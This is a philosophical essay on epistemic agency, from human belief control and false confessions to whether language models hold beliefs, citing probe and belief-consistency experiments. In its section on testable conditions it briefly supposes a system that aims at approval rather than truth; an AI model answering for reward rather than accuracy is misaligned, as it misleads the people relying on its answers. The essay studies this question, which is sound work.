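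It is hard to decide whether believing is more like sitting, which a person does, or being tall, which a person doesn't do. You could get up from a chair for $500,000,000, but you couldn't give up a belief for it. Still, you get up when you learn that the chair is wet, and you stop believing a result when you learn that its author made up the data. In both cases the state continues only as long as you see no good reason to end it. A belief that outlasts all the evidence for it is more like a tan, which stays even if you see good reason to be rid of it. The comparison with sitting therefore supports the view that people have agency over beliefs that still respond to reasons, even if they can't believe at will.

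Simion also objects to the sceptics' focus on belief. Asserting, wondering and inquiring are subject to epistemic norms too, and people do these things just as they perform any ordinary action. Setiya already concedes much of this when discussing gathering evidence and asking other people. Even if the sceptics showed that people don't control their beliefs, people would still control much of their inquiry.

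### Inference as something people do

In *Inference as a mental act*, Hunter defends a more direct kind of control. In his example, Jones sees heavy rain and concludes that the snow on the ski slopes will soon melt. Hunter thinks that Jones herself causes this belief, and that her inference is the *causing* of it, not a separate event that produces it. He compares inferring to crossing your legs, which is itself a change in your position, rather than to cutting your nails, where you do something with the clippers and shorter nails result.

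Gilbert Ryle objected that inferring can't be an action because it takes no time. Nobody says "I began to infer it but had to stop for lunch." Hunter replies that causings in general take no time. You can hold a pose for twenty seconds, but it makes no sense to ask whether the holding was fast or slow. David Owens objected that once we look at a suspect's bloody shirt, the evidence determines what we believe and leaves us no alternative. Hunter answers that acting doesn't require a will or an intention. A drop of acetone has no alternative when it touches rubber, but it still melts the rubber.

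These replies rely on the broad sense of action in which fire acts on a log. People who deny that machines are epistemic agents aren't denying that machines act in that sense.

Hunter goes further and argues that when the evidence is good but not conclusive, what a person believes can be up to them. In his example, police officers show Sarah photographs and a signed statement suggesting that her son sells drugs. She considers them carefully and still believes that he doesn't. Hunter thinks this was up to her because it was reasonable to keep her belief and would also have been reasonable to change her mind. He doesn't mean that she decided in advance what to believe, or that she believed it for comfort.

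Philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever leaves two reasonable options. Blake Roeber argues that it sometimes must. As you walk towards a blurred road sign, at some point your evidence supports suspending judgement just as well as believing that the sign says "Exit 15". Kurt Sylvan denies that such cases exist. Roeber replies that even if Sylvan is right, believing at will would be irrational but not impossible.

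A bigger difficulty for Hunter is that someone can have two options without controlling which one they take. A language model can reach different conclusions from the same evidence on two runs because the software picks its words partly by chance, but this hardly makes the conclusion up to the model. For Sarah's belief to be up to her, her own assessment of the evidence has to determine it. Hunter accepts something like this, since he says that to hold back from a conclusion is to take the evidence to be inconclusive. But then her control lies in how she assesses the evidence, and it matters much less that she could reasonably have taken the other option.

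### What follows for machines

If these doubts are right, nobody can argue that AI systems fall short of people because the systems don't control what they believe, since people don't control their beliefs either. A critic might say that the hospital's agent merely reports what its training and the records lead it to report, but Owens says much the same of a person looking at a bloody shirt. Paul Boghossian has written that making a hard-wired algorithm slightly more complex can't turn "mere mechanism" into reasoning. Kornblith replies that human minds are mechanisms too. The critic could still argue that machines have no beliefs, or that machines can't be held to account, but those are different objections.

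The replies answer at most some of these doubts. None shows that we can believe whatever we like, so a machine's inability to do so doesn't count against its being an epistemic agent. We still have voluntary control over much of our inquiry and over which claims we accept as a basis for action. We also control our beliefs in a way that is not voluntary, by holding or dropping them according to how we assess the reasons for them. This second kind of control is more controversial. *Against Epistemic Agency*, a thesis that rejects four common accounts of such agency, denies that even responsiveness to reasons amounts to it.

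The three tasks in the argument for human control depend on these powers in different ways. Framing a question is part of inquiry, and the hospital team can choose to ask about patients starting the drug instead of patients who have taken it for years. The team can also decide at a meeting whether to tell the wards that the drug helps, even if half the people there remain unsure, because this is a decision about what to accept. Interpreting the figures depends more on the control that is not voluntary. A statistician who learns that doctors avoid giving the drug to patients with weak kidneys should lose confidence that it protects them, whatever she hoped to find. To show that the AI agent lacks this control, a critic would have to show that its conclusions don't depend on reasons the way hers do.

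## What epistemic agency requires of a person

A statistician who loses confidence in a drug when she learns how doctors prescribed it is responding to a reason. Most philosophers who believe in epistemic agency start from the ability to respond to reasons. They disagree about what else a person needs, and about what to say about people who have this ability but don't use it.

### Responding to reasons

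McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, asks when people are responsible for what they believe, and gives a necessary condition. A believer is epistemically responsible for a belief only if

- a mechanism of the believer's own forms or sustains it, and
- that mechanism is receptive and reactive to epistemic reasons.

Epistemic reasons are mainly evidence, as opposed to rewards for believing. A mechanism is the process behind a belief, such as perception, memory or reasoning. It has to be the believer's own, which excludes a brain implant that takes over someone's behaviour without their knowledge.

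Receptivity and reactivity come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on them. Someone with a compulsion may know that she shouldn't wash her hands for the hundredth time that day but be unable to stop, which makes her receptive but not reactive.

Both capacities depend on what would happen in other circumstances. To check for receptivity, we imagine the same mechanism operating where the reasons differ, and ask whether the person would notice the difference in a way others could understand. To check for reactivity, we ask whether she would then act accordingly. For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it, and does otherwise for that reason. McHugh requires an appropriate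 range of such situations.

People can fail either test. Someone with a paranoid delusion fails on receptivity because he explains away all the evidence against it or takes that evidence as support. Someone who sincerely judges that nothing supports her prejudice, but still has it, fails on reactivity. A wishful thinker can pass both tests. She may have no good reason for her belief, but she is still responsible for it if stronger evidence would have stopped her from holding it.

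A belief can also agree with the evidence by accident, as Ingrid's did when she saw the black cat. In an example from *Epistemic control without voluntarism* (Kearl, 2023), Tia draws 99 balls from an urn of 100, sees that they are all black, and becomes confident that the last one is black too. Ham draws the same 99 balls, but he becomes equally confident because a hammer hits him on the head in just the right way. Only Tia has made an inference. Kearl's explanation is that she already believed that *if* the first 99 were black, the last would be too, and that this conditional belief worked as a plan that guided her from the evidence to her conclusion.

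Lackey (2020), in *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice*, applies epistemic agency to what people say as well as what they believe. Of the 367 people whom DNA evidence had cleared after conviction in the United States since 1989, 28% had cases that involved a false confession. Some suspects know they are innocent and confess to end the interrogation or avoid punishment. Others come to believe they are guilty. Police questioned Michael Crowe repeatedly about his sister's murder and presented him with false physical evidence, until he said, "All I know is I did it." Investigators later found her blood on the clothes of a drifter who had been in the neighbourhood that night. Lackey holds that interrogators subvert a suspect's epistemic agency whether or not the suspect comes to believe the confession.

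Lackey contrasts these suspects with a creationist teacher who tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The teacher doesn't believe this, but she says it because she knows that the evidence strongly supports it. Lackey counts the statement as an expression of the teacher's epistemic agency because it responds to the evidence, even though her belief doesn't. If that is right, people can exercise epistemic agency in saying something they don't believe.

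*Responsibility for Believing* (Hieronymi, 2008) starts from the question "Why?" A person is *answerable* for something exactly when others can rightly ask for her reasons for it, if she had any. Someone who asks why she believes something wants the considerations that she takes to show that the belief is true, rather than the belief's causes. She can answer "no reason", just as you can answer "none" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. Replying "I have no pockets" is different, because it rejects the assumption that you have a pocket.

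The assumption about belief is that the person has settled a question for herself. To believe that the butler did it is to have settled whether he did it, so it always makes sense to ask a believer why she believes it. Hieronymi allows that an answer as simple as "it just seems that way" can be good enough in some contexts.

### A capacity that nothing blocks

Simion thinks that accounts of this kind have trouble with people who ignore their reasons. A driver might see a child drowning in a lake and drive on because he is looking forward to a party. He hasn't responded to his moral reasons, but he has still exercised his moral agency, though badly. Similarly, if a statement expresses epistemic agency only when it responds to evidence, then a liar's statement is no more his own than a confession extracted by torture.

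Simion calls her alternative *Exercise Minimalism*. Something a person does is an exercise of her epistemic agency just in case

- epistemic norms govern it, and
- she has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the epistemic reasons that those norms generate.

"Does" here includes believing. The second condition relies on a distinction between capacity and ability. A virtuoso pianist under water still has the capacity to play, but she can't play because her situation blocks it. A person's condition, or "shape", can also block a capacity, as when someone slips her a drug that makes her hallucinate. If nothing blocks the capacity, she exercises her agency whether she uses the capacity well or badly. A liar therefore exercises his epistemic agency, but a suspect worn down by days of psychological torture does not.

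This seems to make agency too easy to exercise. Someone watching Netflix may have an unobstructed capacity to play the piano, but she isn't exercising her agency as a pianist. Simion replies that people can't opt out of epistemic norms the way they can opt out of playing the piano, and that an unobstructed epistemic capacity always shows in what they judge and say.

Simion's criticism works against the view that only an *actual* response to evidence expresses epistemic agency. It is less clear that Lackey holds this view, since she writes that a liar's intention to deceive doesn't interfere with the liar's ability to respond to reasons. Against Fischer and Ravizza, Simion describes a man so strongly disposed to lie for no good reason that he fails their reactivity condition. She says it would be odd if lying more stubbornly made his lies less his own. But a man whom no reason could stop from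 lying is a lot like the woman who can't stop washing her hands. To treat them differently, Simion needs a way to distinguish a thoroughly bad habit from a blocked capacity.

### Judging one's own competence

Ernest Sosa's account requires more than responding to evidence. In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, Sosa (2015) distinguishes two levels of knowledge. A person has *animal* knowledge when her belief is true because of her competence, even if she doesn't know she is competent. For example, people with blindsight can correctly report things they have no experience of seeing. If such a person doesn't know she has this competence, her knowledge is merely animal. *Reflective* knowledge also requires the person to endorse her belief as the product of a reliable enough competence, though she may do this quickly and without being aware of it.

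Sosa makes a related distinction between *functional* and *judgmental* belief. A functional belief guides action and may be impossible to put into words. A driver deep in conversation brakes at a red light because of such a belief. A judgmental belief is a disposition to judge, and judging is affirming something, in thought or speech, while sincerely trying to get it right. People rely on functional beliefs for most of everyday life. In a court or a laboratory, they need judgmental beliefs, because others must be able to discuss those beliefs and weigh them against the rest of the evidence.

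A person considering a question can affirm, deny or suspend judgement. To choose well, she has to assess what Sosa calls her skill, shape and situation. For example, a witness should ask whether she is good at recognising faces, whether she was sober, and whether the street was well lit. If the risk of error is too high, she should suspend judgement. For Sosa, this means deliberately holding back from both affirming and denying, which is more than having no opinion.

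Kornblith's doubts about reflection lead him to deny that reflective knowledge is superior. He says we could just as well define "consultative knowledge" as whatever people know after asking their friends, and nobody would think this a separate kind of knowledge. Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, replies that a driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice a strange noise and take the car to a mechanic. Similarly, people who can't observe their own mental processes can notice that a particular friend is often wrong, or that one newspaper is more accurate than another. This is a good defence of Sosa, since checking one's skill, shape and situation mostly requires facts about one's track record, how much one has drunk and the lighting. It doesn't show that people check often enough or do it well.

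A review of Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a harder problem about what choice is. Sosa holds that a person chooses to judge, while a heart doesn't choose to pump blood. Mechanisms also perform well or badly, so the distinction depends on choice. But the reviewer finds nothing in the book that explains choice without relying on closely related ideas such as freedom, responsibility and agency itself, and asks how people who judge are more than large information-processing systems. Without an answer, Sosa's account describes a structure that a machine might share and requires the machine to choose as well, but doesn't explain what choosing would involve.

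In *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge*, Mason argues that reflecting on our own beliefs amounts to agency only when we take a deliberative stance towards them. She borrows the distinction between deliberative and theoretical stances from Richard Moran. In the theoretical stance, I note that I believe something in much the same way as I note my height. In the deliberative stance, I ask whether the belief is reasonable, and my answer can change what I believe. A weather forecaster who knows he is overconfident but goes on issuing the same forecasts has taken only the theoretical stance.

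### Answering to other people

On the accounts described so far, a person could be an epistemic agent alone. Social accounts deny this or add further requirements. In 1956, Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can do so when others ask, rather than describing it psychologically.

In *Epistemic Ecology*, Elgin (2025) treats people as agents rather than onlookers because, individually and together, they construct the practices and principles they use to correct their mistakes. As New Books Network describes her model, individuals rely on standards their community has endorsed and also contribute to those standards. Elgin has also argued that people are epistemically responsible when they reason only from beliefs and principles they could advocate and endorse in a community of epistemic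 equals. When the statistician adjusts for each patient's kidney health, she uses a method that other people developed and tested. If she finds a flaw in it, she can try to persuade them to change it.

Gunn and Lynch (2021), in *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, define epistemic agency as the capacity to take responsibility for our own epistemically relevant mental states and for our wider contributions to our epistemic environment. The first part of the definition covers a narrow sense of agency, which includes changing one's own beliefs, and the second covers a broad sense, which includes changing what other people know and the norms they use. A doctor who reads a new trial and stops believing that a drug works exercises agency in the narrow sense. If she also gets her hospital to demand better evidence before it recommends drugs, she exercises it in the broad sense.

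A person can know something without being able to add it to what others know, especially if nobody listens to her. *“Knower” as an Ethical Concept* (Congdon, 2018) connects being a knower with mutual recognition between people. Recognition does affect what a person can do with her knowledge. If a sexist police officer dismisses a woman's accurate report of an assault, she can't add it to what the police know. But the officer wrongs her because she knows what happened, so his recognition can't be what makes her a knower.

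### Testing the accounts on five cases

The table shows whether someone, or something, exercises epistemic agency under each account. Some verdicts are the philosophers' own, and others come from applying their definitions.

| Case | Reasons-responsiveness | Minimalism | Reflective judgement | Social accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | No | No | No | No |
| Small child | Not enough to be responsible | To a lesser degree | Mostly animal knowledge | Still learning to |
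| George, who ignores women's testimony | Depends on how we describe the mechanism | Not in this belief, but he is to blame for it | Yes, but badly | Yes, and he owes others reasons |
| Coerced confession | No | Depends on the method | Not if she only wants it to end | No |
| Expert who can't give reasons | Yes, if her view follows the evidence | Yes | Fully only if she knows she is reliable | Only if others can check her record |

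A thermometer's reading follows the temperature very closely, but a thermometer is not an epistemic agent, so tracking a fact isn't enough for epistemic agency. Lackey distinguishes evidence that a belief is false from evidence that its source is unreliable. Someone who reads 35 degrees and then notices the sun shining directly on the thermometer has evidence of the second kind and stops trusting the reading. The thermometer can't do this. Something causes it to read 35, but it has no reason of its own for that reading.

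McHugh says that small children aren't responsible for any of their beliefs, because they don't own the mechanisms behind them in the sense that responsibility requires, and may lack a general capacity to respond to reasons. Simion treats the difference between a three-year-old and an adult as one of degree, which is why we blame three-year-olds less for saying things that are false. The two views are closer than they look. When a child sees that the biscuit tin is empty, she stops believing there are biscuits in it, and McHugh could accept that she is responding to evidence while denying that she is responsible for the result. The social accounts suggest that adults ask children "How do you know?" before the children can answer properly because being asked is part of how they learn to give reasons.

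George is a sexist who forms beliefs sensibly except when women speak. His colleague Dan, a notorious liar on a certain topic, makes a claim about it, and Anna, a colleague who is an expert, says the opposite. George believes Dan. Simion holds him responsible for this belief because the bias behind it is his own fault. On McHugh's account, the verdict depends on how we describe the mechanism that produced the belief. George's way of judging what people tell him responds to reasons fairly often, but his way of judging what *women* tell him doesn't, and McHugh's definition doesn't specify which description to use.

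George's case is also a problem for Simion. She uses it to argue that Lackey's account wrongly denies that his belief expresses his epistemic agency. But because his bias blocks his capacity, the belief isn't an exercise of his agency on Simion's account either. He differs from the torture victim only in being at fault, and that fault is doubtful if he grew up among people who shared his prejudice. Lackey could also blame him for acquiring the prejudice.

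Sosa's account does better here. George is trying to get it right when he affirms what Dan says, but he mistakes a prejudice for good sense and so misjudges whether he is in fit shape to judge. The fault then lies in how he judges now. On social accounts, his fault can be that he owes Anna a reason and doesn't have one. These accounts have trouble if everyone in the department shares his prejudice, because the department's standards would then excuse him. Elgin's community of equals could avoid this, but only if Anna counts as an equal whatever the department thinks.

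In their review of Lackey's later book, *Criminal Testimonial Injustice*, Glomski and Friedman report that interrogators can bypass, exploit or subvert a suspect's agency to get a confession. Exhaustion bypasses it. Among false confessions with a recorded interrogation length, the average was 16.3 hours. Lies about the evidence exploit it, and threats subvert it. Lackey holds that the suspect's epistemic agency suffers in all three cases. Simion thinks that only exhaustion prevents a suspect from exercising it. A deceived suspect is still reasoning, but from false premises. A threatened suspect can still weigh the evidence, although she has much stronger practical reasons to confess.

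An experiment by Robert Nash and Kimberly Wade supports Simion on deception. They showed participants doctored video of themselves appearing to take money from a "bank" during a gambling game. Everyone signed a confession, and 63% fully believed they had done it. The participants were responding to what looked like good evidence, as a scientist does when a colleague gives her fabricated data. The experimenters misused the participants' ability to respond to evidence, but the participants still had that ability and were using it. Lackey can still say that deceiving a suspect wrongs her as an epistemic agent, since people can exercise an ability while someone else abuses it.

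The social accounts draw attention to what happens after a confession is extracted. Courts often trust it more than years of denials. Lackey compares this with ancient Athens, where courts usually accepted the testimony of enslaved people only if it came from torture. Those courts used enslaved people as sources of information but gave them no standing to offer reasons of their own. A person can therefore be a source that others rely on without being someone whose reasons they have to consider.

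Imagine a nurse who predicts which patients will develop a kidney complication. She is right nine times out of ten but can't explain how she does it. Mason discusses two similar characters from earlier debates. Norman is a clairvoyant who can reliably tell where the president is, and Mr. Truetemp has a device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature, so he works much like a thermometer. Neither knows that he is reliable.

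The nurse differs from Truetemp if she would change her opinion on learning that she had been looking at another patient's chart. That would be enough for the reasons-responsiveness accounts, and Hieronymi could accept "he just looks wrong to me" as an answer. Sosa would want her to know how reliable she is. If the ward keeps a record of her hunches and shows it to her, she can endorse them and tell her colleagues, "I've been right nine times in ten." That gives them a reason to believe her, but they still wouldn't know what is wrong with the patient. They can check her record but not her reasoning, which may be enough for deciding whom to monitor more closely but is a weak basis for changing how the hospital treats everyone.

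### Conditions that could be tested on a machine

These accounts give six conditions that one can look for in a machine as well as in a person.

| Condition | What to look for | Which accounts require it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-like states | Lasting states that represent how things are and affect many different answers | Reflective judgement; reasons-responsiveness and minimalism when they apply to beliefs |
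| Epistemic aims | Effort to be right even when another answer would bring more reward | Reflective judgement |
| Response to evidence | Conclusions that change when relevant evidence changes and stay put when it doesn't | All, though minimalism requires only the capacity |
| Monitoring of its own competence | Holding back when error is likely | Reflective judgement |
| Choice of questions | Choosing, revising or dropping questions for reasons | None strictly; broad social agency comes closest |
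| Answerability | Giving the reasons it actually relied on, to people entitled to ask for them | Hieronymi's version of reasons-responsiveness; social accounts |

**Belief-like states** matter less to some of these accounts than one might expect. Lackey and Simion both apply their accounts to statements, and the example of the creationist teacher shows that a statement can be responsive to evidence even if the speaker doesn't believe it. A machine without beliefs about its topic might therefore still meet the condition on evidence. The comparison is inexact because the teacher has beliefs about what the evidence supports.

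**Epistemic aims** are hard to establish from correct answers alone, since a system that aims only at approval will also answer correctly whenever people approve of correct answers. The useful evidence comes from cases where the true answer differs from the rewarded one. Simion doesn't need this condition because, on her view, epistemic norms apply to people whatever their aims.

**Response to evidence** is in one respect easier to test in a machine than in a person. McHugh's definition depends on how the same mechanism would behave if the evidence were different. A laboratory can rerun a program with one figure changed, but nobody can rerun the statistician's judgment that way. The tests should include evidence that a source is unreliable, since the thermometer fails with evidence of that kind. As with George, testers also have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Simion's condition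 is harder to test. A system that ignores evidence may lack the capacity to respond to it, or something may be blocking that capacity, and only further tests under other conditions could show which.

**Monitoring of its own competence** can be tested by varying skill, shape and situation separately. One can vary skill by asking about a subject the system handles badly, shape by removing part of its working memory, and situation by giving it a blurred scan, and see whether it suspends judgement in each case. On Mason's distinction, a low confidence score that doesn't affect what the system goes on to affirm is like the forecaster's knowledge that he is overconfident.

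None of the definitions strictly requires **choice of questions**. Sosa's agent chooses whether to affirm, deny or suspend judgment once a question has come up, and Simion says that epistemic norms govern wondering and inquiring, but not that an agent must choose what to inquire into. Elgin's definition and Gunn and Lynch's come closest, since shaping what a community knows naturally includes shaping what it asks. Someone who argues that only an epistemic agent can frame a research question therefore has to show why framing one requires the capacities in these definitions, or add choice of questions to the requirements.

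**Answerability** can only partly be tested in a laboratory. Researchers can check whether the reasons a system gives are the ones that produced its conclusion, and whether it withdraws the conclusion when those reasons turn out to be bad. For Hieronymi, answerability requires only that others can rightly demand a person's reasons. In a stronger sense, an answerable person also bears the consequences of error, as a doctor does when she can lose her licence. Timaite and Castelle's point about institutions applies to this stronger sense, so no laboratory test can settle whether a system meets it.

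## Whether an AI system can hold beliefs and have epistemic aims

Critics say that language models cannot have belief-like states or epistemic aims because of how they produce text, while defenders mostly start from what the systems do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so experiments alone are unlikely to end them, though experiments can still show which of the more specific claims hold up.

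### Text as a walk on a graph

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models are not epistemic agents because of how the models generate text. They describe each token in the vocabulary as a point, with arrows to the tokens that could come next. Each arrow has the probability that the model gives to that next token, and an answer is a path along the arrows. Developers can make the choice of tokens more or less random, but nothing in the procedure refers to truth. True and false sentences come from the same distribution, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard invented facts as normal output rather than a malfunction. They think larger models only estimate the probabilities better.

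They also name a difference between people and models at each of their seven stages of judgement.

| Difference | People | Language models, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations |
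| Motivation | Have goals, emotions and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and alternatives | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have something at stake | Lose nothing by being wrong |

The objections about grounding, motivation and metacognition matter most here, because each, if correct, would rule out a condition for epistemic agency. The grounding objection is that a model never encounters the things its words describe. A person who hears "say that again and see what happens" also hears the tone and sees the speaker's face, while a model reading a transcript may miss the threat. If nothing connects the model's internal states to the world, they can't be beliefs about the world. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think models that accept images have the same problem,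 since they don't move around and explore.

The objection about motivation is that training reduces a model's prediction errors without making it care about anything. Further training on human ratings makes it behave as if it had preferences, but on this view it still has no goals. As for metacognition, people notice that they might be wrong, check, and sometimes withhold judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words don't reflect any internal sign of uncertainty.

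*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the University of Toronto, similarly argues that model outputs aren't knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. The paper draws on the psychologist Keith Stanovich's division of the mind into autonomous, algorithmic and reflective parts. It grants that models are good at autonomous and algorithmic work, such as recognising patterns and developing hypotheses, but reserves reflective control for people. Normative commitment, which roughly means standing behind a claim and accepting that others may demand reasons for it, is closely related to answerability. Reflective regulation and resistance to revision are easier to test in a laboratory.

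The objection that a model cannot suspend judgement because it must always produce tokens is weak, since those tokens can be "I don't know". A person who suspends judgement by saying "I don't know" also produces words. Experiments can test whether a model says this when it is likely to be wrong.

### Whether predicting words rules out a model of the world

The graph describes a language model's output, and the same description fits a doctor dictating a letter. Each possible next word has some probability, given what she has said so far and what she knows about the patient, but nobody concludes from this that she has no beliefs about the patient. The description doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. Two programs could take exactly the same walk through the graph even if one looked up the probabilities in an enormous table of word sequences and the other worked out what situation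 the text describes and derived them from that.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss an experiment that helps distinguish these possibilities. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in Othello, a board game with 64 squares, without describing the board or the rules. The model learned to continue the lists mostly with legal moves, although the game has far too many positions for it to have memorised them all. The researchers then trained a simple program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the model had come to carry information about the board even though it was trained only to continue lists of moves.

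A thermometer carries information but has no beliefs, so Goldstein and Levinstein consider four further conditions from philosophical theories of representation. A system's internal states should affect what it does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all four conditions, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

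A defender of the graph argument could reply that word prediction explains everything a model does, so we don't need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that this reply works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. We can explain why someone takes an umbrella by citing her neurons or her belief that it will rain, and accepting the first explanation doesn't require us to give up the second. Word prediction is also a poor explanation in one respect, because it fits anything a model writes, right or wrong, and so doesn't help predict which questions the model will get right.

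Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the reply works in some cases. If a model describes a conscious experience, the human descriptions of experience in its training text may fully explain its description. Reasoning is different, because continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" correctly can itself be reasoning. A model might learn to do this by learning to reason, and being trained to predict words doesn't rule that out. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) illustrate the general point with a van Gogh painting. The painting consists of pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* pigment in oil.

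The grounding objection needs a separate answer, since an Othello board is a very small world. Cappelen and Dever say they can think and talk about the Tianzi mountains in China without having been there, because of what other people have said. In their view, training text connects a model to the world in a similar way, through writers who dealt with the things they wrote about. This explains how a model's words could refer to mountains, but it is less convincing as an account of good judgement, because someone who reads about distant mountains has usually climbed a hill and can tell when a description makes no sense.

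Tools connect a system more directly to the world. When the hospital's agent runs its statistics package, the figure "6 in 100" enters the agent's text because of what happened to patients. If more of them had fallen ill, the figure would have been different, and so would the probabilities of the words that followed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues may still be right that tools don't make the model itself more of a knower. That claim is harder to defend for the whole system, including the software that fetches the figures, though the system still has to rely on those figures when it reaches a conclusion.

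Their objection about causality also still applies in a weaker form. Chai and Railton note that a layered network can hold higher-order patterns that work somewhat like categories and regularities, as well as simple associations between words. Such models can answer "What if?" questions, but Chai and Railton still consider this ability relatively shallow.

### From correct answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations rather than from claims about internal states. One such observation is that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that language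 models are full cognitive agents, though perhaps very unlike us in some ways.

Each step can be questioned. Radford's Albert, who seems to know a date without believing it, may be an exception to the step from knowledge to belief. But Cappelen and Dever treat the steps as good evidence rather than strict rules. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, they say, we can reasonably conclude he is the murderer even though he could be innocent.

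With language models, though, we have a specific reason for doubt, because they learned from a vast number of answers written by people. This is more like finding Jones with the knife on a film set, where the same evidence counts for much less until we have looked more closely. Cappelen and Dever also give a lot of weight to the impressions of hundreds of millions of users. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which makes those impressions less reliable.

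Another difficulty is how they answer objections. If a critic argues that desire requires pleasure and that models feel none, one reply they give is that models have desires and so must feel pleasure. They offer other replies, but someone who is always willing to reason this way will never find evidence against their view.

Interpretationism, the kind of view Dennett holds, is easier to test because it attributes beliefs to whatever we can predict well by treating it as a rational believer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two versions. Donald Davidson wanted to work out what someone believes, wants and means from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts, including what happens inside the person. The way a model computes its next word is therefore irrelevant to whether it has beliefs on Davidson's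 version, but it could matter on Lewis's, as could results like those of the Othello probe. The usual objection is that interpretationism attributes beliefs too readily, and Grzankowski and colleagues mention that it might count even a chess computer as a believer.

Marchal and colleagues define an epistemic AI agent by its pursuit of epistemic goals, such as acquiring information and avoiding error, and by its effects on what others can know. This definition sets aside the question of whether the system has beliefs. They note that their approach fits reliabilism, since a system can reliably track the truth without understanding anything. *Meaning and Agency in Large Language Models* (Huespe, 2025) similarly describes how models take part in conversation without assuming that they have human mental processes.

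This kind of definition is useful for deciding what to regulate. A system that runs thousands of simulations and publishes the results will change what people believe, whatever is going on inside it. But satisfying the definition doesn't show that a system meets the more demanding conditions, because a system can pursue an epistemic goal that a person gave it without caring whether it gets the answer right.

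### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on interpretationism. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model answered sixteen separate questions, of which three asked how likely something was, in different formats, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

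If the model has a degree of belief *z* that a patient is ill, this one number should explain all sixteen answers. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0

where *a*ⱼ = 1 means choosing the action in question *j*, and logit(*x*) is log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). In words, the more strongly the model believes that the patient is ill, the more likely it is to order the test, though how readily it does so can vary between questions. They estimated α and β from some of the cases. Then they took new cases, estimated *z* from some of a model's answers, and used it to predict the others.

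For the most capable models, the predictions ordered answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also worded the same choice in different ways. A model might be told to order a test if the chance of disease is above a third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that testing is a bet at two to one, all of which imply the same threshold. Weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting a bet, while the wording had little effect on the strongest models.

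This is good evidence of belief-like states that affect many different answers. It isn't proof of belief, because a simple calculator that gave each patient one risk score and compared it with a threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly. The comparison is less apt for the best models, because a calculator couldn't play Werewolf, and a formula fitted to two of the domains still predicted these models' decisions in the third. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

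Their experiment also makes it less clear what holds the beliefs. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and repeatedly asked for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which round the answer followed. A model may therefore have a somewhat different view in each conversation.

Training can produce longer-lasting states. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that trained beliefs persisted above chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. They also affected behaviour on unrelated tasks, although not always as expected. Models trained to believe they were unlovable expected worse treatment from other people, but only slightly worse than models with other negative beliefs expected. Confidence and willingness to persist with hard problems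 depended on whether a belief was positive or negative, not on its subject. Some of these states therefore seem more like a general outlook than a specific belief.

### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two people can give a coin the same chance of landing heads but need very different amounts of evidence to change their minds. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the estimate the *content* of a belief and the amount of new evidence it is worth its *weight*. Someone who begins with no idea how biased a coin is, and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should give heads on the next toss a probability of

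*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5 for the chance of heads. But after one more head, the first estimate should rise to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. A belief based on 64 tosses should have a weight of 64, however the person found out about them.

Li and colleagues gave nine models either a full record of 64 tosses or a sentence stating the totals. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. When the models answered without reasoning first, their estimates moved as if the original 64 tosses had numbered between 20 and 53 with the full record, and between 9 and 151 with only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

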